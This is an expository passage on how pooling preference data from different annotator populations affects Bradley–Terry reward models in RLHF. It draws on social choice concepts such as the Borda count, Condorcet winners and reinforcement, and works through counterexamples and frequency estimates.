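Developers usually put every population's comparisons into one dataset and train a single reward model on it, which is simpler than training separate models. The guarantees of scoring rules cover this procedure in one case, even though it doesn't visibly add up points or rewards. Annotators must compare every pair equally often, and the model must be able to give each response any reward. If some pairs are compared more often than others, or if rewards are computed from shared features, pooling can reverse a preference shared by models trained separately on each population.

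### Balanced comparisons produce the Borda order

Bradley–Terry training looks for the rewards that maximise the log-likelihood $L$. At the maximum, the derivative of $L$ with respect to each reward is zero. If $n_{xy}$ is the number of comparisons between $x$ and $y$, this gives, for every response $x$,

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \#\{x \succ y\} = \sum_{y \neq x} n_{xy}\,\sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big).$$

The left side is the number of comparisons that $x$ won, and the right side is its expected number of wins under the fitted model. So a fitted Bradley–Terry model matches every response's total wins, though it usually can't match the win rate on every pair.

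Now suppose the comparisons are balanced, with $N$ for every pair. Let $W(x)$ be the number of wins, and add $N/2$ to both sides, as if each response had also met itself $N$ times and won half of those comparisons:

$$W(x) + \tfrac{N}{2} = N \sum_{y} \sigma\big(r(x)-r(y)\big).$$

The sum now runs over all responses, including $x$ itself, so the right side is the same increasing function of $r(x)$ for every response. A response with more wins must therefore have a higher reward, which means the rewards rank responses by Borda count.

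Halpern and colleagues trace the matching of wins back to Ernst Zermelo. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated the result for RLHF. They assume unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a reward that can be set independently for each response. They also add a penalty of $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\sum_x r(x)^2$ to the loss, which guarantees a single finite solution even if some response never loses. The penalty adds a term proportional to $r(x)$ to the right side of the equation, so that side still increases with $r(x)$ and the order stays the same.

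Separability follows because each response's wins add up when populations are merged. If two populations have $N_P$ and $N_Q$ comparisons for every pair, their union has $N_P + N_Q$ for every pair, and a response with more wins than another in both populations has more in the union. The rewards themselves don't add up, but the union keeps any order that both populations share. The fitted model also overrules the same majorities as the Borda count. For the nine annotators, it puts *b* about 0.15 above the Condorcet winner *a*.

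Halpern and colleagues prove a version that doesn't require exact balance. The two responses in each comparison are independent draws from some distribution $D$, so common responses appear more often than rare ones. The rewards then rank responses by their chance of beating a random draw from $D$. If both populations use the same $D$, a response's chance in the union is a weighted average of its chances in the two populations, so separability still holds. Two vendors who sample pairs from the same language model meet this condition, but a developer who collects a second round of feedback on a newer model does not, because $D$ has changed.

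Developers who ask annotators to rank a whole slate of responses also get balanced comparisons for that slate, since a ranking orders every pair once. But Halpern and colleagues report that many developers then replace the answers on each pair with the majority's answer before training. On balanced data, this changes the Borda order to the order of Copeland scores, and the guarantee no longer holds. In the earlier example with seven responses, two populations with the same Copeland ranking produced a different one when merged. The guarantee holds again if the developer takes each population's majorities separately and pools the resulting labels. In the example, *a* then has 5 + 6 wins to *b*'s 4 + 5. However, this method gives a population of three as much weight as a population of five.

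### Two datasets that agree and a pool that doesn't

With uneven coverage, the number of wins no longer determines the order. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example with three responses.

| Pair | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* against *c* | 6–4 | 6–4 | 12–8 |
| *c* against *b* | 100–1 | – | 100–1 |
| *b* against *a* | – | 100–1 | 100–1 |

The comparisons in each dataset form a chain without a loop, so a model trained on that dataset alone can match its win rates exactly. Under the Bradley–Terry model, both separately trained models put *a* ahead of *c* by $\log(6/4) \approx 0.405$. But the pooled comparisons form a loop, and no rewards can match all three win rates. Noothigattu and colleagues work out this example for the *Thurstone–Mosteller model*, which uses the cumulative normal curve instead of the logistic curve. The table below gives the rewards under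 both the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone–Mosteller models, with the reward of *a* fixed at 0.

| Model and response | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Sum of the two | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, *b* | −5.01 | 4.61 | −0.41 | 1.95 |
| Bradley–Terry, *c* | −0.41 | −0.41 | −0.81 | **3.90** |
| Thurstone–Mosteller, *b* | −2.58 | 2.33 | −0.25 | 0.99 |
| Thurstone–Mosteller, *c* | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.51 | **1.97** |

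Both separate models rank *a* above *c*, but the pooled model ranks *c* far above *a*. It predicts that *a* will win 2% of its comparisons with *c*, although *a* won 60% of them in each dataset.

The problem comes from *b*, which the annotators for dataset 1 consider terrible and those for dataset 2 consider excellent. The pooled model has to give *b* a single reward, which links the comparisons involving *a* to those involving *c*. Since *c* nearly always beat *b*, and *b* nearly always beat *a*, the model gives *c* a much higher reward than *a*. Adding the rewards of the two separate models avoids this, because each model gives *b* its own reward. Those two rewards nearly cancel, while the leads of *a* over *c* in the two models add up to 0.81.

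The failure also occurs with much less lopsided records. If both 100–1 records were 5–1, the pooled Bradley–Terry model would tie all three responses, and from 6–1 upwards it would put *c* above *a*. The failure doesn't depend on the missing pairs either. Suppose we add one comparison to each dataset, with *a* beating *b* in dataset 1 and *b* beating *c* in dataset 2. Both populations have then compared every pair, and both separate models still put *a* ahead of *c*, but the pooled model puts *c* ahead of *a* by about 3.75.

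More data on the disputed pair would eventually help. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that an extra win for *a* over *c* never lowers *a* relative to any other response and never raises *c*. But in the original example *a* would need 96 straight wins over *c* to move back ahead, or more than 475 further comparisons if it kept winning at its old rate of 60%.

### A different noise model doesn't help

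Let $F$ be the function that turns a gap in reward into a chance of winning a comparison. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood training violates separability whenever $F$ is strictly increasing, differentiable and strictly log-concave (the slope of $\log F$ keeps falling as the gap grows). The logistic and normal cumulative distribution functions both meet these conditions.

The proof starts from the same example, with the record of *a* against *c* changed to exactly 5–5 in each dataset. In the pool, *c* and *a* are then mirror images, so *b*'s fitted reward must be exactly halfway between theirs. If *c*'s reward were equal to *a*'s or lower, raising *c* and lowering *a* would increase the likelihood, because *c* beat *b* and *b* beat *a* so often. So *c* is strictly above *a*. A tiny lead for *a* over *c* in each dataset then makes each separate model rank *a* higher,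 but the pooled model still ranks *c* higher because the fitted rewards change continuously with the data.

The logistic curve satisfies separability when the data are balanced. Its equation gives the difference between actual and expected wins equal weight on every pair, so only total wins determine the order. The Thurstone–Mosteller equation gives these differences more weight on pairs with a large gap in reward, so total wins no longer determine the order. Noothigattu and colleagues found that Thurstone–Mosteller violates separability even on some balanced datasets.

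### Which shared verdicts are safe

A developer who cares about one pair, $x$ and $y$, doesn't need balance everywhere. Suppose that annotators have compared $x$ and $y$ equally often with each third response $z$, say $n_z$ times each. Subtracting the equation for $y$ from the one for $x$ gives

$$W(x) - W(y) = n_{xy}\big[2\sigma(r(x)-r(y)) - 1\big] + \sum_{z} n_z\big[\sigma(r(x)-r(z)) - \sigma(r(y)-r(z))\big].$$

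Every bracket is positive if $r(x) > r(y)$ and negative if $r(x) < r(y)$. The Bradley–Terry model therefore orders this pair by wins, however uneven the rest of the data is. If the condition holds in both populations, it also holds in their union, so a model trained on the union keeps any verdict on the pair that the two populations share.

In the example, dataset 1 has 101 comparisons of *c* with *b* and none of *a* with *b*, and dataset 2 has the reverse. Pooling makes these numbers equal, so the pooled model orders *a* and *c* by wins, of which *a* has 13 and *c* has 108. The separate models do not follow the number of wins. The model trained on dataset 1 ranks *a* above *c*, although *a* won only 6 comparisons and *c* won 104. This ranking is right because almost all of *c*'s wins were against *b*, which was never compared with *a* in that dataset.

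Even without any balance, a shared verdict on two responses survives pooling if those are the only responses the populations have in common. For any fixed gap between the two responses' rewards, each population's other responses can be given their best-fitting rewards without affecting the other population. Each population's log-likelihood then depends only on the gap and has a single peak. The sum of the two log-likelihoods must peak between the separate peaks, and if both of those favour *a*, so does every gap between them. A reversal therefore requires at least one further response that both populations have judged, like *b* in the example.

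Pooling also cannot reverse a shared verdict if one response dominates the other in both populations' raw counts. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that *a* never gets a lower reward than *b* if it won most of their direct comparisons and, against every third response, has more wins and fewer losses than *b*. The proof shows that in any fit that violates this, swapping the rewards of *a* and *b* raises the likelihood. These inequalities still hold when the two populations' counts are added, so *a* also dominates *b* in the pool.

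### Agreement for different reasons

These results assume that each response's reward can be set independently. Annotators often compare just two responses to each prompt. With independent rewards, each prompt would then be a separate two-way vote, and no shared verdict could be lost. But a reward model computes all its rewards from the same parameters, so judgments about one pair affect how the model ranks the responses in other pairs.

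Ge and colleagues proved that training a reward model on pooled comparisons can fail to preserve even a unanimous preference when rewards are weighted sums of features. Their theorem covers Bradley–Terry training and any other loss $\ell$ that falls below $\ell(0)$ somewhere and is either convex and nondecreasing or strictly convex. They present the result as a failure of Pareto optimality, but their construction uses two groups with complete agreement within each group, so it also shows that merging groups can lose a preference they share.

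The construction places three responses at $a = (2,1)$, $b = (1,1)$ and $c = (0,0)$, and gives each a near-copy:

$$a' = a + (-\varepsilon, 0), \qquad b' = b + (-\varepsilon, 0), \qquad c' = c + (-\varepsilon, \delta\varepsilon),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is small and $\delta$ lies between 0 and 1. The larger group ranks the responses $a, a', b, b', c', c$ and the smaller group ranks them $c', c, b', b, a', a$. Both groups put $c'$ above $c$.

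Nasipuri and colleagues note that the proof by Ge and colleagues contains a wrong value that can be corrected. The proof states that the weights $(1,1)$ produce the larger group's ranking, but those weights give $c'$ a reward of $-(1-\delta)\varepsilon$, below $c$'s reward of 0. The theorem still holds because the weights $(1,K)$ work for any $K$ above $1/\delta$, since $c'$ then gets $(K\delta - 1)\varepsilon > 0$ and the other responses stay in order.

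In this example, $\delta = 1/2$, $K = 3$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, with two annotators in the larger group and one in the smaller. The last column gives approximate rewards from Bradley–Terry training on data from all three annotators.

| Response | Features | Larger group, weights (1, 3) | Smaller group, weights (−1, 0) | Pooled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 5 | −2 | 0.94 |
| $a'$ | (1.99, 1) | 4.99 | −1.99 | 0.93 |
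| $b$ | (1, 1) | 4 | −1 | 0.47 |
| $b'$ | (0.99, 1) | 3.99 | −0.99 | 0.47 |
| $c'$ | (−0.01, 0.005) | 0.005 | 0.01 | **−0.005** |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | **0** |

A reward model trained on either group alone ranks $c'$ above $c$, because scaling up that group's weights drives the loss towards its minimum, which the loss could not approach if any pair were ordered wrongly. But the model trained on the pooled comparisons has weights of about 0.46 and 0.01 and ranks $c$ above $c'$.

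Both groups prefer $c'$ to $c$, the larger for its slightly higher second feature and the smaller for its slightly lower first feature. The groups disagree on the big comparisons, such as $a$ against $c$, and a moderate positive weight on the first feature is enough to fit the 2–1 split fairly well. The pooled model therefore reflects neither group's reason for preferring $c'$. It rewards the first feature, which the smaller group dislikes, and nearly ignores the second, which the larger group values most. Adding the groups' own rewards would keep the shared verdict, because any positive combination of them is higher for $c'$ than for $c$.

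Every annotator ranks all six responses, so missing comparisons don't explain the failure. If rewards could be set freely, $c'$ would rank above $c$ because it has more wins. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, attribute the failure to a limit on the model's weights. When annotators disagree about a pair, the loss penalises a large reward gap in either direction, which keeps the weights from growing too large. The model then uses its limited weights to fit comparisons that are frequent or whose responses lie far apart. Near-copies like $c$ and $c'$ contribute almost nothing to the loss, whichever ranks higher.

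They show that an explicit budget on the weights has the same effect with a single annotator. Let the annotator's weights be $(\tfrac12, 1)$ and the responses be $a = (1,0)$, $b = (0,0)$ and $c = (-0.01, 0.01)$, so the annotator prefers *c* to *b*. If the fitted weights must have length 1, the best fit is close to $(1,0)$, which ranks *b* above *c*. A heavily regularised model can thus lose a population's unanimous verdict before any populations are merged. Adding the rewards of separate models preserves only the verdicts those models share, and these may not include every verdict the annotators share.

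### Larger reward models

Hollender and Kraiczy showed that a reward model can reverse unanimous preferences even when it isn't restricted to linear rewards. They kept the annotators linear but allowed the reward model to be any polynomial up to a fixed degree $d$. The result holds for a strictly convex, differentiable loss that is bounded below and increasing at zero, such as the Bradley–Terry loss.

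The example again has two groups. Two thirds of the annotators care only about a feature $u$ and the rest only about a feature $v$, and each group wants more of its feature. In one pair, everyone prefers $(\delta,\delta)$ to $(0,0)$ because it is slightly higher in both features. The remaining responses lie on $d$ parallel lines, along which every gain of 1 in $u$ comes with a loss of 2 in $v$. The groups disagree about all of these, and the pooled comparisons favour more $u$ because the group that wants it is larger. But $u+v$ falls as $u$ rises along these lines. The responses on them are placed so that $-u-v$ is the only polynomial of degree $d$ or less that fits them perfectly, apart from an added constant. The trained model is close to this polynomial, so it penalises both features, although nobody dislikes either, and ranks $(\delta,\delta)$ below $(0,0)$.

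This takes $d(d+1)+2$ responses, which is 4 for linear rewards, 8 for quadratic ones and 112 for degree 10. A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of 2 or more, if the size of their parameters is suitably limited. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that it extends to deeper networks and to transformers, the architecture behind language models.

So for any fixed model, some dataset makes it fail. Conversely, for any fixed set of responses, a flexible enough model can give each response its own reward, which restores the Borda guarantee on balanced data. But a model that treats every response as a separate case has learned nothing it can apply to new ones, so developers can't solve the problem just by making the model larger. These worst-case constructions don't show how often trained reward models reverse a unanimous preference; that has to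 be measured empirically.

### Even coverage of directions

Changing the data works better, at least in theory. When preferences are linear, a comparison between *a* and *b* matters only through the difference between their feature vectors. Its direction determines who prefers which response, and its length determines how strongly the comparison affects the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy consider ideal data in which the differences have length 1 and cover all directions uniformly. They prove that linear rewards then agree with every unanimous preference, even on pairs that nobody compared, provided at least two annotators have weights pointing in different directions. The theorem holds for convex, nondecreasing losses that are differentiable, bounded below and increasing at zero.

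The proof works by rotating the fitted weights. With uniform data, each annotator's contribution to the loss depends only on the length of the fitted weights and the angle between them and the annotator's own weights. If the fitted weights get a unanimous preference wrong, rotating them towards the direction everyone prefers, without changing their length, can reduce that angle for every annotator at once. This lowers every annotator's contribution to the loss, so the original weights weren't optimal.

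For the Bradley–Terry loss, ideal data guarantee full separability as well. The loss on a comparison that the model gets right by a gap $z$ splits into two parts:

$$\log(1+e^{-z}) = \log\big(2\cosh\tfrac{z}{2}\big) - \tfrac{z}{2}.$$

The first part is the same whichever response won, and its sum over all directions depends only on the length of the fitted weights $\theta$. The second part is linear in $\theta$. By symmetry, its total for annotator $i$ is a constant times $\theta \cdot u_i$, where $u_i$ is that annotator's weight vector scaled to length 1. The best $\theta$ therefore points in the direction of $\sum_i u_i$. Merging two populations adds their sums, which is the linear counterpart of adding Borda counts, so any pair that both populations' models order the same way keeps its order.

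Such a rule can't always follow majorities. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that majority preferences can lose even with ideal data. If 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another, following every majority would mean adopting the first set, but Bradley–Terry training produces weights almost halfway between the two. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that following the majority is desirable in this case.

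The difference vectors' lengths matter too. Hollender and Kraiczy give a two-dimensional example where the directions are uniform but the lengths vary with direction, and training again reverses a unanimous preference. Rescaling every difference vector to length 1 before computing the loss removes this problem without changing which response any linear annotator prefers. Covering the directions evenly is much harder because real responses cluster and embeddings can have hundreds of dimensions. Hollender and Kraiczy leave open how many comparisons would come close enough to even coverage.

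### Identical rewards still survive

If training on each population's comparisons gives the same list of rewards, training on the pooled comparisons gives that list too, regardless of coverage or features. The earlier argument showed this for Bradley–Terry training, but it applies to any loss and any class of models, including neural networks, as long as training finds the true minimum.

The guarantee holds if the developer averages the loss over comparisons and then adds a regularisation penalty, as Siththaranjan and colleagues do for the comparisons of a fixed set of pairs, because the pooled objective is then a weighted average of the separate ones. If the developer instead sums the loss and adds a fixed penalty, the penalty matters less in the larger dataset, so pooling two identical datasets would give larger rewards than training on either alone.

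### Collecting comparisons for a pooled model

*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* explains why coverage has so much influence. Bradley–Terry training picks the rewards whose predicted win rates are closest on average to the true ones, with each pair weighted by how often annotators compared it. If some set of rewards fits all the true win rates, it is best under any weighting. But pooling populations that disagree usually leaves no exact fit, even if each population had one. Which preferences prevail then depends partly on which pairs the developer chose to show annotators.

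The safest design is to have every population compare all pairs in a common set of responses equally often, or rank the whole set. If the data already exist, the developer can reweight them so that every pair counts the same, but the result depends on whether this is done before or after pooling. In the version of the example where both datasets have at least one comparison for every pair, reweighting within each dataset and then adding the win rates gives *a* 2.21, *b* 2.00 and *c* 1.79, so *a* stays above *c*. Pooling first and then reweighting gives *a* 0.62, *b* 1.00 and *c* 1.38, so the reversal remains. Once the counts are pooled, dataset 1 determines nearly all of the win rate between *b* and *c*, and dataset 2 determines nearly all of the win rate between *a* and *b*.

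However, reweighting can't replace missing data. In the reweighted dataset 1, a single answer about *a* and *b* counts as much as 101 answers about *b* and *c*. If that one annotator had preferred *b*, the reweighted model for dataset 1 would have put *c* above *a*, and there would have been no shared verdict.

Weights can also deal with near-copies, which distort the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues describe a method by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that weights each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it, so that paraphrases of an answer share the weight of one answer. The method then weights each comparison by the product of its two responses' weights. This has the same form as drawing both responses from a distribution $D$, so separability holds if every population uses the same responses and weights. It is not guaranteed if each vendor computes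 weights from its own collection.

For models that rely on features, Hollender and Kraiczy suggest examining the rescaled difference vectors, for example with principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Directions that few comparisons cover are candidates for more weight or new data. Hollender and Kraiczy have in mind a setting where the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and unanimity is fairly common. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that one of Anthropic's public datasets already combines comparisons that annotators judged for helpfulness with others that they judged for harmlessness, and that a reward model trained on both can't distinguish which standard applied. They propose training models that return a range of possible rewards for each response instead of one number. A wide range is a sign that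 the sources may disagree about that response, as the two datasets did about *b*.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove that the best fit to pooled comparisons is unique, up to an added constant, only if a chain of comparisons links every pair of responses. If two vendors judge separate sets of responses, a model that fits each response's reward separately can't place one set relative to the other. If only one pair links the sets, that pair's win rate alone determines the distance between them, so five noisy answers might decide whether all of one vendor's responses rank above all of the other's. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* finds that training can also recover the rewards from fewer answers when the comparisons are well connected or when preferences on the compared pairs are clear.

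## How often merging breaks agreement and how often majorities are overruled

The counterexamples so far prove that failures can happen, but some of them needed carefully chosen numbers. How often failures happen depends on the data a developer is likely to have, so calculating a frequency requires an assumption about how preferences arise. The usual assumption is that preferences are drawn at random from a specified distribution, which makes the calculation possible but doesn't describe any real group of annotators.

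### Random win shares

Noothigattu and colleagues estimated how often reward training overrules majorities that are consistent with each other. They took three responses, kept only the datasets in which the majorities form a ranking, and drew the size of each majority uniformly between 50% and 100%. The Thurstone–Mosteller model returned a different ranking in 17.8% of these datasets and the Bradley–Terry model in 16.6%.

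When comparisons are balanced, the Bradley–Terry rate has an exact value, because the model orders responses by Borda count. Let the majorities for *a* over *b*, *a* over *c* and *b* over *c* exceed one half by $u$, $v$ and $w$. Then *a* wins a total share of $1+u+v$ in its two pairings and *b* wins $1-u+w$, so *b* overtakes *a* when

$$w > 2u + v.$$

If $u$, $v$ and $w$ are uniform between 0 and ½, this happens one time in 12. By the same reasoning, *c* overtakes *b* one time in 12. The two can't happen together, so the failure rate is 1/6.

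The inequality also shows that the majorities the model overrules are narrow ones, for *a* over *b*, that occur alongside a wide one, for *b* over *c*. In these datasets, the overruled majorities average 56%. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, *a* beats both *b* and *c* by 3 to 2, and *b* beats *c* by 10 to 1. Bradley–Terry training gives *a* a reward of 0, *b* 0.32 and *c* −1.26, so *b* ranks first.

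To test separability, Noothigattu and colleagues drew pairs of datasets, again with three responses and balanced comparisons. In about 1.5% of these dataset pairs, merging made the Thurstone–Mosteller model reverse the order of two responses that it had ranked the same way in both datasets. The rate rises with the number of responses because there are more rankings that merging can reverse. For the Bradley–Terry model, the rate is exactly zero on such data because wins add up when datasets merge.

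The 1.5% rate of losing shared verdicts and the 17.8% rate of overruling majorities aren't directly comparable because they cover different sets of cases. The 17.8% excludes datasets with circular majorities, where pairwise majority consistency doesn't apply. If win shares are uniform between 0 and 100%, a quarter of datasets are circular, so the model overrules a coherent majority ranking in about 13% of all datasets. The 1.5% includes mergers in which the two fitted rankings are exact opposites and so share no verdicts. Two independent rankings of three responses share one and a half pairwise verdicts on average, so the model loses roughly 1% of shared verdicts.

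Neither number applies to unbalanced data, where Bradley–Terry training can fail separability too. How often it fails there would depend mostly on how uneven the coverage is, which the developer controls.

### Random rankings

Drawing each win share independently ignores that people's preferences are usually transitive. If 90% of annotators prefer *a* to *b* and 90% prefer *b* to *c*, transitivity means that at least 80% prefer *a* to *c*. A third of all combinations of win shares for *a*, *b* and *c* are impossible if each annotator ranks the three options.

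Social choice theorists therefore usually draw rankings at random. Under *impartial culture*, each annotator independently holds each possible ranking with equal probability. Under *impartial anonymous culture*, every possible set of counts of how many annotators hold each ranking is equally likely, so lopsided populations are much more common. With 10,000 annotators, the typical majority between two options under impartial culture is only about 50.4%.

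For three responses and many annotators, the models give the following rates.

| Random model | Majorities form a cycle | Borda count misses an existing Condorcet winner |
|---|---|---|
| Independent win shares | 25% | 8.3% |
| Impartial culture | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| Impartial anonymous culture | 6.3% | 8.9% |

The frequency of cycles varies by a factor of four across the models, but the Borda count misses between a twelfth and a tenth of Condorcet winners in all of them. A rule's *Condorcet efficiency* is the chance that it picks the Condorcet winner if there is one. *Condorcet efficiency of general weighted scoring rules under IAC*, by Diss, Kamwa and colleagues, studies how this chance changes when voters may abstain or rank candidates as equal, as annotators often do.

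Cycles are rarer in small populations. Embar and Zeilberger, in *Counting Condorcet*, prove that with three candidates and $2n-1$ voters, exactly

$$\frac{(n+3)(n+2)(n+1)\,n\,(n-1)}{60}$$

divisions of the voters among the six rankings produce a cycle. For three voters that is 2 divisions out of 56, or 3.6%, and for nine voters it is 112 out of 2,002, or 5.6%. The share approaches one sixteenth as the electorate grows.

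### How often majority rules lose a shared winner

*Are Condorcet procedures so bad according to the reinforcement axiom?* (Courtin, Mbih and Moyouwou, 2012) studies how often rules that elect Condorcet winners violate reinforcement. If the same response is the Condorcet winner in both populations, it also wins in the union, so a shared winner can lose in the union only if at least one population has a cycle. The frequency of such cycles therefore limits how often any of these rules can violate reinforcement.

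Let $c$ be the chance of a cycle, and suppose that the two populations are independent and the rule treats the responses alike. Among mergers with a shared winner, the share at risk is then

$$1-(1-c)^2,$$

which is 16.8% under impartial culture and 12.1% under impartial anonymous culture.

The actual rate is lower, because most shared winners at risk survive. Condorcet proposed dropping the narrowest majority in a cycle, which for three responses always gives the same winner as Kemeny's rule. Suppose one population has the cycle *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*, with the last majority the narrowest, so that *a* wins. The other population has *a* as its Condorcet winner. Then *a* loses in the union only if its lead over *c* in the second population is smaller than its loss to *c* in the first, and the second population prefers *c* to *b* by more than it prefers *a* to *c*.

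With independent win shares and populations of equal size, these conditions and the corresponding ones for two cyclic populations can be integrated exactly. The rule loses 7/256 of shared winners, or 2.7%, although 44% are at risk. In the same model, the Borda count never loses a shared winner but passes over 8.3% of Condorcet winners. The first figure is a percentage of mergers with a shared winner, and the 8.3% is a percentage of single populations with a Condorcet winner. Even so, choosing between these rules appears to mean accepting one fairly uncommon failure or the other.

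The ceiling doesn't apply to instant runoff, the rule Freedman mainly uses for juries of reward models. In the earlier example of the single transferable vote, *a* was the Condorcet winner in both groups but lost when the groups were merged. *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules* proves that every rule in a family that includes instant runoff can violate reinforcement.

### Cycles among many responses

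Three responses are few by the standards of language models, which can produce any number. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that with $n$ responses and at least three annotators, under impartial culture,

$$\Pr(\text{some majorities form a cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

for some positive constants $c_1$ and $c_2$. The chance that every majority fits into one ranking thus shrinks exponentially as responses are added.

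When three annotators rank responses at random, a cycle becomes more likely as the number of responses grows. Any given three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If the responses are divided into separate groups of three, each group has this chance independently of the others. Thirty responses contain ten such groups, which alone make the chance of at least one cycle more than 43%. With 300 responses, it is above 99%. The true chances are higher still, since a cycle can also involve responses from different groups.

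Liu and colleagues extend the result to the *Luce model*, in which some responses are more popular than others. Each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those left with probability proportional to its weight. The bound keeps its form as long as all weights lie between two fixed positive numbers, but its constants then depend on those numbers and on the number of annotators.

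Condorcet winners also become rare, but more slowly. With $m$ annotators and $n$ responses, the chance that one exists falls roughly as $n^{1-m/\lceil m/2\rceil}$. For three annotators the chance falls as $1/\sqrt n$, so quadrupling the number of responses halves it. Liu and colleagues show that the chance still goes to zero even if a minority of the annotators hold arbitrary rankings, as long as the others follow the model.

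The result on cycles comes from increasing the number of responses, though Dong and colleagues cite it as a result about increasing the number of annotators. With three responses under impartial culture, going from three annotators to a very large number raises the chance of a cycle only from 5.6% to 8.8%. Under the Luce model, adding annotators can all but eliminate cycles. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1, each annotator prefers the first to the second with probability 60%, the second to the third with probability 67%, and the first to the third with probability 75%. In a large enough population, the majorities almost certainly follow these probabilities and rank the responses without a cycle.

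Independence is the most important assumption in both models. Annotators draw their rankings independently of one another, and knowing how an annotator orders three responses doesn't help predict how that person orders three others. Real tastes, however, are connected. If the population consists of two camps of unequal size, and everyone within a camp has the same ranking, the majorities always match the larger camp's ranking, so there is never a cycle, even with a million responses.

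A cycle among some of the responses is also less harmful than the theorem might suggest. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats them all, so every majority rule still has a clear winner. They acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses, which is far from the limit their theorems describe. Under rules that add scores, a verdict shared by separate populations survives merging even when there are cycles.

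### One label for each comparison

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it can overrule majorities. They attribute this to the fact that developers rarely have two people judge the same pair of responses. They prove that if each pair has exactly one label, Bradley–Terry training ranks any Condorcet winner first and reproduces the majority ranking whenever one exists.

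When each pair has one label, the dataset is balanced, so the rewards rank responses by their number of wins. A response that won all its comparisons has the most wins and so gets the highest reward. If the labels form a ranking, ordering the responses by wins gives the same ranking. A wide majority can't outweigh a narrow one because every recorded majority is 1 to 0.

But these are majorities of the recorded labels, which can differ from majorities in the population. Suppose 60% of people prefer *a* to each of three other responses, and a different, randomly chosen person judges each pair. The chance that *a* wins all three of its comparisons is $0.6^3$, or 22%. With eight other responses, it is 1.7%. The theorem's guarantee covers whichever response wins all its recorded comparisons, which usually won't be the one most people prefer.

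In the procedure that Xiao and colleagues cite from OpenAI, a labeller ranks between four and nine responses to a prompt. If one person ranks the whole set, the fitted rewards reproduce that person's ranking, according to the theorem. This is reassuring about the training method, but the theorem doesn't cover majorities among several people. It also assumes that each response has its own separate reward. A real reward model shares parameters across prompts, so the judgements of people who disagree affect the same parameters even if no two of them saw the same pair.

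Merging can end the protection. For example, three vendors might each employ one annotator to judge the same four responses, with two annotators ranking them *abcd* and the third ranking them *bcda*. Each vendor's data satisfy the assumption, and each vendor's model reproduces its annotator's ranking. In the merged data, *a* beats each of the others by 2 to 1, for 6 wins in total. But *b* has 7, with 1 against *a* and 3 each against *c* and *d*. The pooled model therefore ranks *b* first, although *a* is the Condorcet winner. Because the comparisons are balanced, the pooled model still keeps every pairwise preference that all three vendors share.

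For data with several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues propose a loss that counts only the majority's choice on each pair, as Ge and colleagues did for linear rewards. They show that the loss orders responses by Copeland score when each response has its own reward and every annotator ranks all the responses. Under these conditions, it respects majority rankings and, unlike the linear version, unanimous preferences. Like Copeland's rule, however, it isn't consistent under merging.

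According to Xiao and colleagues, ordinary training behaves well largely by accident, because labels are expensive. On their account, a developer who starts buying several labels per pair to learn more about disagreement would also start overruling majorities unless they changed the loss.

### Populations with shared tastes

Real annotators have much in common, which raises some of these rates and lowers others. Cycles become rarer. Of the American and Australian elections that Foley and Maskin cite, 3 out of 340 (0.9%) had no Condorcet winner, compared with 6% to 9% for random rankings of just three candidates. If feedback populations resembled those electorates, majority rules would lose a shared winner in at most 1.8% of mergers, which is twice the frequency of cycles. This upper bound holds however strongly the two populations' preferences are correlated, and a developer can calculate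 it for any set of responses with enough labels to estimate the majorities.

The Borda count benefits less reliably. It overrules few majorities if most of them are large, but it can fail systematically when a population is split into two camps. In the earlier colour example, red won although 60% of people put blue first. Every population with this split gives the same result, so the 8% to 10% figure from random models doesn't apply to such populations.

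The 1.5% rate for Thurstone–Mosteller is similarly hard to generalize. Populations with similar tastes share more verdicts, usually by wider margins, so merging should break a smaller fraction of them. When populations disagree strongly about one response and compare it with different rivals, merging can break the same shared verdict every time. Bradley–Terry's rate of zero on balanced data with a separate reward for each response does generalize, because the proof requires no assumptions about how preferences arise.

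Shared features can matter more than any of these effects. In the random datasets with three responses, Bradley–Terry training reverses one of the three majorities in a sixth of cases, which amounts to 5.6% of all majorities. On the Habermas Machine rankings, Nasipuri and colleagues found that a linear Bradley–Terry model reversed 17.5% of majorities. The comparison is rough because the populations and the numbers of responses differ, but most of the gap probably comes from using one set of weights for 500 questions.

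### Measuring a merger on real feedback

Pooled opinions in real preference data also don't fit a single list of rewards. Dong and colleagues used ratings of jokes, rankings of types of sushi and human judgements of chatbot dialogues. On the jokes and the sushi, the part of the training loss caused by inconsistent pooled preferences rose as the model distinguished more items. This loss doesn't measure how often majorities form cycles, because a reward model may be unable to fit the win rates even when the majorities form a ranking. Dong and colleagues also pooled all the raters of each dataset from the start, so their results don't test merging.

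A direct test needs feedback labeled with each annotator's group, such as their country, and some overlap in the responses that the groups judged. The developer would fit one reward model to each group's feedback and another to the pooled feedback, then find the pairs of responses that all the group models order the same way and count how many the pooled model reverses. The count should include responses that no annotator saw, since a reward model is meant to score those too.

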